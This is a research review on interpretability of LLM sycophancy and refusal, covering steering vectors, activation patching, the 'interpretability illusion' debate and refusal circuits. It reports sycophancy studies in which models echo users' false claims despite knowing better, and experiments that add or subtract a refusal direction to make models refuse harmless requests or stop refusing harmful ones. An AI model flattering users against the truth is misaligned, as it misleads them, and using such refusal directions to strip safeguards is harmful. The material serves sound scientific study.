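In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the routes are separate. They wrote exchanges in which a user makes a claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, to rule out simple ignorance as the reason for agreeing with a false claim. They used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts to compute differences in means for sycophantic agreement (echoing a false claim), genuine agreement (echoing a true one) and praise.

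In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction was nearly at right angles to both agreement directions at every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Steering was also selective. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
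| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The separation was weaker on less artificial tests. In one benchmark, a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The benchmark doesn't test praise directly, so the evidence that praise is separate comes mainly from replies to which the researchers had added flattering phrases.

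Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a single vector worked for earlier researchers because a difference in means overlaps with every component that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose the first number in a model's activation vector stands for praise and the second for agreement, and all the sycophantic examples are high on both. The difference in means is then roughly (1, 1), and adding it makes the model praise more and agree more. A researcher who measures only "sycophancy" therefore sees one vector controlling one behaviour.

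### A category the model need not have

The same reasoning applies to the finer categories. Suppose a model's activations record only whether a reply agrees with the user and whether it is true.

| Reply | Agrees | True |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Correct disagreement | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 0 |

A researcher collects equal numbers of each and, for each kind of agreement, subtracts the average of the other three kinds. For sycophantic agreement she gets

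$$(1, 0) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}\right),$$

and for genuine agreement

$$(1, 1) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The dot product is 4/9 − 4/9 = 0, so the two directions she has found are at right angles. She labels one of them "sycophantic agreement", although the model has no separate variable for sycophancy. Steering could be selective too, because adding the first direction pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both effects favour echoing the user's claim when it is false, but they work against each other when it is true.

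This toy model also reproduces the pattern across layers. In layers before the model has computed what is true, the second number is 0 for every reply, so both directions are (2/3, 0) and their cosine is 1. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2–10 of Qwen3-30B and about 0.07 by layer 25. Their results therefore fit both a model that represents sycophantic agreement as such and one that represents only agreement and truth. The paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

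The difficulty applies to any vector made by contrasting two sets of examples. The researcher chooses the sets, and the vector includes every average difference between them. Steering succeeds if the model uses any of these differences. Success therefore shows that the vector contains something that affects the behaviour, but not that the model groups cases the way the researcher did. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern that labels for features and attention heads may reflect subjective human choices. They also note that several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour.

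Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, show how easily researchers can find their chosen categories in a model. Drawing on personality psychology, they defined three modes of sycophancy in advance: warmth, approval-seeking and avoidance of conflict. They ran Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations with a system prompt for each mode. From layer 14 onwards, probes distinguished the modes perfectly, which is unsurprising because the model had read different instructions for each. Probes also reached 96.7% when the situation alone was meant to induce the mode. But those situations differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting regularities in the text.

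Their other tests give less support to the idea of three separate causes. The modes used largely the same attention heads. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that mode's effect. But removing each mode's directions from a run in that mode had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. So adding these directions could steer the model even though it didn't depend much on them.

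### Transfer as a test of the category

Researchers who find directions can reply that if a category existed only in their examples, a vector built from those examples should fail on new kinds of prompt or disturb unrelated behaviours. When the vector transfers and acts selectively, that is evidence that the model treats the cases alike. The toy model shows that this evidence is limited, because a vector that mixes agreement and falsehood would also transfer. When a vector fails to transfer, the failure can help show which cases the model treats differently.

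Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested transfer between factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then endorses the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

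| Probe and test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion vector could shift the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector could shift it by only 19. So the two kinds of sycophancy seem to be a single behaviour in Gemma but separate behaviours in Llama. Because the same categories gave different results in the two models, the categories alone probably don't determine the result. Part of the difference may still come from the data, since each model generated its own replies.

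The distinction has some practical value. With a single combined vector, Baez and colleagues could lower opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14% before too many replies became unclassifiable. With separate vectors for facts and opinions, they reached 7%. The gain was smaller for factual sycophancy, which was 11% with the combined vector and 9% with separate ones.

### Which components carry the user's opinion?

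Studies of attention heads have the same problem of choosing a contrast. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states the right one. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads most affected by this difference were also among those most affected by whether a statement was true or false. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy only moved from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway.

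Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, object that this contrast probably found heads for truthfulness. The user states an opinion in both sets of prompts, so the opinion cancels out, as the second number did in the film-review example, and the remaining difference is whether the opinion is correct. The silencing result fits their reading, because silencing heads that detect the error should make sycophancy more common, whereas silencing heads that drive sycophancy should make it rarer.

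Chen and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without a stated opinion. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote, for instance, "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied activations at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. As a control, they used prompts with no opinion and swapped two answer labels, so that the right answer had a new letter. Copying had almost no effect there before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

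A small set of heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Probes could recover the user's preferred answer from these heads' output, and removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

The researchers then changed how the user expressed the opinion and ranked the early heads by their effect again. Eight of the top ten were the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected only after the model's first answer, and when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. But when the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. The correlation between heads' effects was 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 in the other settings. Several of the heads specific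 to this kind of pushback carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues propose that these heads suppress it. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for the opinion heads because it comes mainly from probes.

In these models, then, adopting a user's stated opinion and giving in when a user merely expresses doubt have at least partly different causes, even when the wrong answer looks the same. Chen and colleagues also started from a contrast they chose, so tracing heads doesn't protect against a badly chosen category. Their evidence is stronger because they tested the same heads on four other kinds of pressure and got a different result for one of them. Researchers who look for directions can run the same check on vectors, as Baez and colleagues did.

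Even a vector that passes may not be the one the model relies on. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any examples of sycophancy. These vectors had 68% of the standard vector's effect on sycophancy in one model and 98% in another.

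## Can an intervention change behaviour without finding the model's own mechanism?

Role vectors affect sycophancy, perhaps because roles play a part in how the model normally comes to agree with users, but many unrelated vectors may have the same effect. The most serious technical objection to steering and patching is that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect through a route the model never uses on ordinary text.

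### How a patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a version of activation patching that changes only one direction. Instead of copying a whole activation from run A into run B, the researcher copies only its position along a vector $v$ of length 1:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

Suppose one part of a model holds two numbers. The first tracks a concept, but no later part uses it. The second would change the output if it were not 0, but it is always 0. Two inputs that differ in the concept give $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$.

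Patching either number by itself does nothing. Copying the first gives (1, 0), which no later part can distinguish from (−1, 0), and copying the second replaces 0 with 0. But consider the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have positions $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

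The second number is now 1, a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the output changes. The diagonal correlates with the concept through the first number but affects the output through the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first number, which the model doesn't read, "disconnected" and the second, which is constant in ordinary runs, "dormant".

In a working network, the concept has to reach the output by some other path, which in the toy network is a third number. An input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. For $x = -1$, the activation is (−1, 0, −1). Patching the first two numbers along their diagonal, from a run with $x = 1$, changes the activation to (0, 1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The network now behaves as if its input were 1, although the third number, which normally carries the signal,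 is still −1.

The same arithmetic shows that the diagonal would pass the other tests that researchers apply to directions. A probe can read $x$ from it, and adding a multiple of it changes the output. Erasing it turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, whose output is $-x + x = 0$ for every $x$. The diagonal therefore meets Harding's three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. So even when adding and removing a direction both change the output, the direction may not be part of the model's own mechanism.

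### The name-position experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit for this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name position to avoid, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task.

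To find a direction for name position, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model respond as though the names had swapped places. They searched the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and, separately, the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP reduces 3,072 hidden numbers to 768 when it writes to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. The researchers could remove the part of any direction that lay in those dimensions. For the residual stream, they removed the part that has no effect on where the three main name-copying heads attend.

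The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the model has no preference left on average.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

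As in the toy example, patching one direction in the MLP helps even though patching the whole MLP doesn't, and removing the ignored part of that direction eliminates most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a more powerful direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names. The direction in the residual stream shows none of these signs.

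They also trained directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The effect again depended on the ignored part. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, defended it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that removing the ignored part of a direction can also make a genuine direction look like an illusion. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But the output doesn't change if the third number rises by 2 while the second falls by 1, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is ignored too. Without that part, patching from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$ moves the output to −0.6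 instead of 1, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". The toy network's output can be written as $x - x + x$. The diagonal contributes the first $x$, the direction at right angles to it, (1, −1, 0), contributes $-x$, and the third number contributes the last $x$. On this description, the patch changes a real signal that another signal normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice between the descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. They find cancellation implausible in real models, because nearly every intermediate MLP would need a pair of strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights makes their reading more likely than Wu and colleagues' reading.

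The reply also criticises the experiments. Patching the MLP direction switched GPT-2's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and Wu and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a failure to find anything. They point out that log-odds can halve while the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. However, GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. Cutting the log-odds by 46.7% would reduce that to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large effect for a component the circuit hardly uses.

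Their objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

The reply shows that the removal test can't identify an illusion by itself, and it weakens the evidence from factual recall. But a successful patch still isn't enough to infer the model's normal mechanism. That inference is weakest when an optimiser has searched for the direction in a space with many dimensions that the model ignores. Most directions for refusal, truth and sycophancy are averages taken from the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer because every update at a token passes through it. The refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues are more likely to be illusions of this kind because they came from training instead of averaging.

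### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

A similar problem had already appeared in research on editing facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to find the layers where a model stores a fact, then replaced the fact with a small edit to the weights of one MLP. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that such edits also work in layers where patching indicates the fact isn't stored.

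Hase and colleagues argue that a successful edit doesn't by itself show that editing works better where the evidence for storage is stronger, or that the chosen place is necessary or the best one. Many researchers had treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They closely imitated these edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing each MLP activation along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the edit almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore create a new route to the new answer in an MLP that never held the old one. This is acceptable if the aim is to change the model, but it makes the edit poor evidence of where the fact was.

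Similarly, if steering with a sycophancy vector works best at layer 15, that layer is a good place to intervene, but the model may do the relevant computation elsewhere.

### Activations that the model never produces

Intervening with averages can also activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network with three units that assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Its activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is above zero, which it never is for these four inputs.

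The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so the third unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and becomes active. The other two units stay inactive, so the network assigns the input to class A solely because of a unit that no class A input activates. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 1, 1) also produces class A, but through a unit that class A inputs do activate. A vector can thus change the output through the network's normal mechanism on one input and through an abnormal one on another.

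Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real models: patching with a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Whether the others matter depends on what is being claimed about the intervention. A developer who only wants to control a behaviour may not mind if the intervention works in a way the model normally wouldn't.

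Steering often changes activations by a large amount. In the 2026 experiments in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation itself. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that on AxBench, a benchmark with thousands of concepts to steer towards, stronger steering put more of the concept into the text but steadily made the model less fluent and worse at following instructions. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes repetitive and less predictable text to activations drifting out of their normal range, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage on the same assumption. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* supports this account, since moving steered activations back towards the normal range gave a better balance between concept and fluency.

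Fluent text doesn't guarantee that the model produced it through its normal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at the average strength it has on harmful requests, which avoids extreme values along that direction. But the rest of the activation came from a harmless request, and the model may rarely or never produce that combination without the intervention.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often interventions succeed through routes the model does not normally use. The researchers planted hidden routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These routes were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' ordinary answers. The researchers could switch the routes off to see whether an intervention depended on them. The tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its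 subject.

When DAS could use routes that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them. On verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of route. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from normal ones didn't help identify these false successes. On the pronoun task, they tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes did, by two common measures of distance.

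The results were more reassuring without planted routes. Liu and Chen repeated successful interventions while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer. If an intervention works only by forcing neurons outside those ranges, this restriction should undo much of its effect. At most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods, including differences in means, depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which they had barred from using the main genuine direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement looked suspect.

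This is the best evidence so far that the problem is uncommon for averaged directions, but the check misses almost all false successes of one kind. It caught 80–94% of them when planted routes pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Each task also depended on a single word, unlike refusal or sycophancy.

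### Vectors that behaviour can't tell apart

Even an intervention that uses the normal route may not identify a unique vector. Suppose later layers ignore the third number in an activation. Adding (2, 0, 0) then has the same effect on every output as adding (2, 0, 7), so no test of behaviour can establish which vector represents the concept. Statisticians would call the vector non-identifiable, meaning that the available observations can't determine it.

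Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general case. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ changes the scores for the next token by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each score responds to each number in the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

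and the same holds for any multiple of $v_0$. Infinitely many vectors would then steer the model identically.

The algebra is sound, but it applies only if later layers ignore some direction. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no direction that every later component ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the ignored space indirectly, from how activations vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a dimension can be constant and still affect the output if someone changes it, like the dormant number in the toy example. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the dimensions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

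Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered two models towards five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness, and then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector. On average, this shifted classifiers' scores for the traits in the models' text by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Statisticians often treat shifts below 0.2 as negligible.

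The models' outputs still differed. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen2.5-3B's next-token scores about as far as steering did (118 and 113 for truthfulness). These results show that a trait score can fail to distinguish quite different vectors, not that the vectors are equivalent. This failure is a problem because researchers often judge steering by such scores.

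The evidence for a difference in means also goes beyond behaviour, because researchers compute it from the model's activations on ordinary text. That is a reason to prefer it to a vector chosen only for its effect, although it can still include components that don't affect later layers.

### Checks that reduce the risk

Some precautions are easy to take. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues insist on testing a trained direction on examples not used to train it. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations from their normal distribution and to repeat the intervention in varied contexts. In an extension of their small network, the same patch produced class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another.

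Researchers can also penalise the search for making later activations unusual, as Liu and Chen did with DAS. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mainly through planted routes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It didn't make the restricted form of DAS trustworthy, because most of that form's remaining successes were false.

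The most informative check is to find out which components write to the direction and which read from it. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. They also calculated which change to the residual stream would most affect where the name-copying heads attend. The cosine similarity between that change and the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They could do this because Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit.

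Circuits also have identifiability problems. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of the same small network, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour therefore does not show that it is the only one that can.

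Even the name-position circuit is less definite than it looks in a diagram. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in layer 8 as carrying the position signal. When Wu and colleagues searched for the signal in the outputs of those two heads alone, patching produced the expected answer less than 20% of the time. They needed the other heads in the layer to recover the full signal.

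## Have circuits been found behind these directions?

Arditi and colleagues gave up their search for a refusal circuit, so researchers had no circuit to check the refusal direction against. Several groups have since resumed the search, starting from the direction. They have made progress on refusal, but very little on truth or sycophancy.

The search for circuits involves two questions. The upstream question is how a model computes the refusal signal from the text of a request (the function $f$ in the film-review example). The downstream question is how that signal leads to a refusal (the function $g$). This second question is easier to study because a researcher can create the signal by adding a vector and then follow what changes in the later layers.

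### Following an added vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (April 2026) did this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In all three models, they used a difference in means as the refusal vector. In Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors, one to make the text of refusals more probable and one to make refusals more probable than compliant replies.

Suppose a user asks for five books about machine learning. The model normally lists them, but it refuses when the vector is added. The researchers take one of these replies and run the same text through the model twice, once with the vector added at every token and once without it. They then compare the activations across the whole reply. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the vector. In Gemma, they used 9,724 tokens from 99 steered replies to harmless instructions. They also used unsteered replies, and replies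 to harmful requests with the vector subtracted.

At each token they note which next token the steered model prefers, perhaps "I", and which the unsteered model prefers, perhaps "Here". Their measure $m$ is the score the model gives the first minus the score it gives the second. They skip tokens where both prefer the same next token, since the vector has not changed the choice there.

The next step is to find the edges that carry the effect. Qwen has 195,865 edges from the steering layer onwards, too many to patch one by one across thousands of tokens. The researchers therefore estimate the effect of patching each edge from part $u$ to part $v$:

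$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{i}.$$

The first factor is how much the vector changes the output of $u$. The second is how sensitive $m$ is to a change in the input of $v$, averaged over $T$ runs with gradually stronger steering. An edge scores highly if its sender changes a lot and the preferred token responds to that change. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and drop any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output.

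They then test the resulting circuit $C$ by letting only its edges carry steered activations, while every other edge carries the activations from the unsteered run. Faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{unsteered})}{m(\text{steered}) - m(\text{unsteered})}.$$

For example, if $m$ averages −4 without the vector, 6 with it, and 4.5 when the change passes only through the circuit, faithfulness is (4.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.85, meaning the circuit reproduces 85% of the vector's effect.

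Reaching that level with the difference in means took 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). The two trained vectors in Llama needed 10% and 13% of the edges. These circuits are more faithful than the usual 60–80%, and they cover whole replies. But even the smallest, with 900 edges, is too large for anyone to read as an algorithm, unlike the two-step induction circuit.

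### Different vectors, much the same circuit

The difference in means and the two trained vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by at least about 90%. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while a random circuit of twice the size reproduced it poorly.

This is partly because most of the numbers in each vector have little effect on refusal. The researchers ranked the numbers in Llama's difference-in-means vector by how strongly each one affects refusal, and set the lowest 96% to zero. The reduced vector still made the model refuse 96.5% of harmless instructions, compared with 97% for the full vector. The important numbers overlap across vectors more than chance would predict, but many of the others differ, which lowers the vectors' cosine similarity without changing what they do. This fits the earlier argument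 that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector, and suggests that the circuit is more stable than any single vector.

The overlap is somewhat less surprising than it may seem, because all the vectors act at the same layer and produce the same kind of reply, so they were likely to share the last part of their circuits. The vectors are also not fully independent, because some of the replies used to train the second and third came from a model steered with the first.

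### Where a head attends and what it copies

Like the induction head, any attention head computes where to attend and copies information from there. A steering vector could interfere with either step. It might make heads attend to different words in the request, or copy different information from the same words.

To separate the two, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha steered the models while holding the attention scores at their unsteered values, so that steering could not change which tokens the heads attended to. In other runs, they blocked changes in what the heads copied, or removed the vector from the input to the MLPs. The table gives the percentage of harmless instructions that the steered models refused. Without steering, the models refused 1% or fewer.

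| What the researchers blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Changes in where heads attend | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Averaged over these tests and the ones with the vector subtracted, freezing the attention scores reduced the effect by 8.83%, while freezing what the heads copy reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy. The scores of individual edges support this, since none of the 100 highest-scoring edges for Gemma's difference in means feeds the calculation of where a head attends.

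The researchers worked out what each attention head produces from the steering vector alone and looked up which words this output favours. The results were sometimes meaningful. For example, one head in Gemma's layer 16 favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". When they looked up one of Gemma's trained vectors directly, they got only gibberish, so the later layers had turned an unreadable vector into output recognisably about refusal.

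However, the small role of attention scores is partly a consequence of how the vector enters the model. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a head's output at one position is $\sum_j a_j W h_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention it pays to token $j$, $h_j$ is the activation there and $W$ determines what it copies. The attention values add up to 1. If a researcher adds the same vector $\alpha v$ at every token, the output becomes

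$$\sum_j a_j W (h_j + \alpha v) = \sum_j a_j W h_j + \alpha W v.$$

The extra term $\alpha W v$ is the same wherever the head attends, because the vector is added at every token. On an ordinary harmful request, the signal may be stronger at some tokens than at others, so attention could matter more.

There is some evidence that a model's own refusal-like behaviour works through where heads attend. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got them all right. When each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. A feature that marks the correct answer was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally attend to this option no longer did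 so reliably. A feature linked to refusing and offering an alternative combined with features for detected harm to lower the heads' attention scores for that option. Intervening on the refusal feature confirmed that it causes much of the effect. This doesn't contradict the finding about added vectors, because withholding an answer isn't the same as refusing, and Claude is a different model. But together the findings make it risky to assume that an added vector and a natural signal take the same path.

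### What the downstream circuit leaves out

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied only the edges from the steering layer onwards, since an added vector can't affect anything earlier. Their circuits show how the vector affects later parts of the model, but not how the model produces a refusal on its own, or how much of the computation behind an ordinary refusal uses the same edges. The comparisons on harmful requests come closer to the model's own behaviour, but there too the researchers followed the effect of a vector they had applied.

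The researchers also didn't examine the MLPs in detail, although half of the top 100 edges in Gemma lead into them. They tested only refusal, and only one layer per model.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports using sparse autoencoders to split one model's refusal direction into features, most of which concern tone: hedging, official language, politeness, speaking in the first person, and apology. Only one feature produces the opening word of the refusal ("As"), and the direction's causal effect depends on that word. In that model, at least, the direction looks more like a way of speaking than a representation of danger. However, the paper ranked the features with correlational methods, so the evidence that each one belongs to the refusal is weaker than the evidence about the opening word.

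### Which parts write the direction?

The upstream question has a convenient starting point. The residual stream is a sum, so a difference in means taken from it is also a sum. If $d_c$ is the difference between what part $c$ adds on harmful requests and what it adds on harmless ones, then

$$v = \sum_c d_c, \qquad \text{share of } c = \frac{d_c \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

and the shares add up to 1. In the film-review example $v$ was (2, 0). Suppose an attention layer contributed (1.5, 0.3), one MLP (0.7, −0.3) and another MLP (−0.2, 0). Their shares are 0.75, 0.35 and −0.1, and the negative share means that the last MLP pushes against the direction.

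Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, did this for four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They searched for a set of attention layers and MLPs that jointly account for the direction's effect on refusal. The set they found contained 28–48% of the components before the layer where they took the direction. These components supplied 50–63% of the direction, and the many components outside the set each supplied a little of the rest. Attention layers made the largest single contributions, while those of MLPs were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3 4B, two MLPs had outputs that pointed against the direction.

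Siu and colleagues conclude that a structured, identifiable mechanism assembles the direction. That conclusion is generous, since a third of the available parts produce a little over half of the vector. The parts are also coarse, because each attention layer contains many heads. Reblitz-Richardson measured heads individually in OLMo-3 and found that the most important one supplied 11.7% of the heads' contribution and the top ten together supplied 45%. MLPs supplied 38% of the whole signal. None of the top ten heads simply copied a cue for harm from the request, so identifying the heads that contribute most doesn't show what they respond to.

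*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, a brief, unpublished research application by Tan, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Tan compared a few prompts that differ in one word, such as plans to start a gang and to start a business. Eight attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to this word wrote much of the refusal signal. But they seemed not to matter for prompts with a different structure, and Tan came to doubt that a crisp circuit for refusal exists. The experiment is too small to settle much, but it illustrates the risk that a circuit found with one prompt template is specific to that template rather than to the behaviour.

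### From recognising harm to refusing

The broadest upstream evidence comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and the chat model its developers made from it. For every attention layer and MLP, they measured how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests using only what that component adds to the residual stream. They also measured how far this addition moved the model towards words that begin refusals and away from words that begin helpful answers, and how much larger that shift was for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

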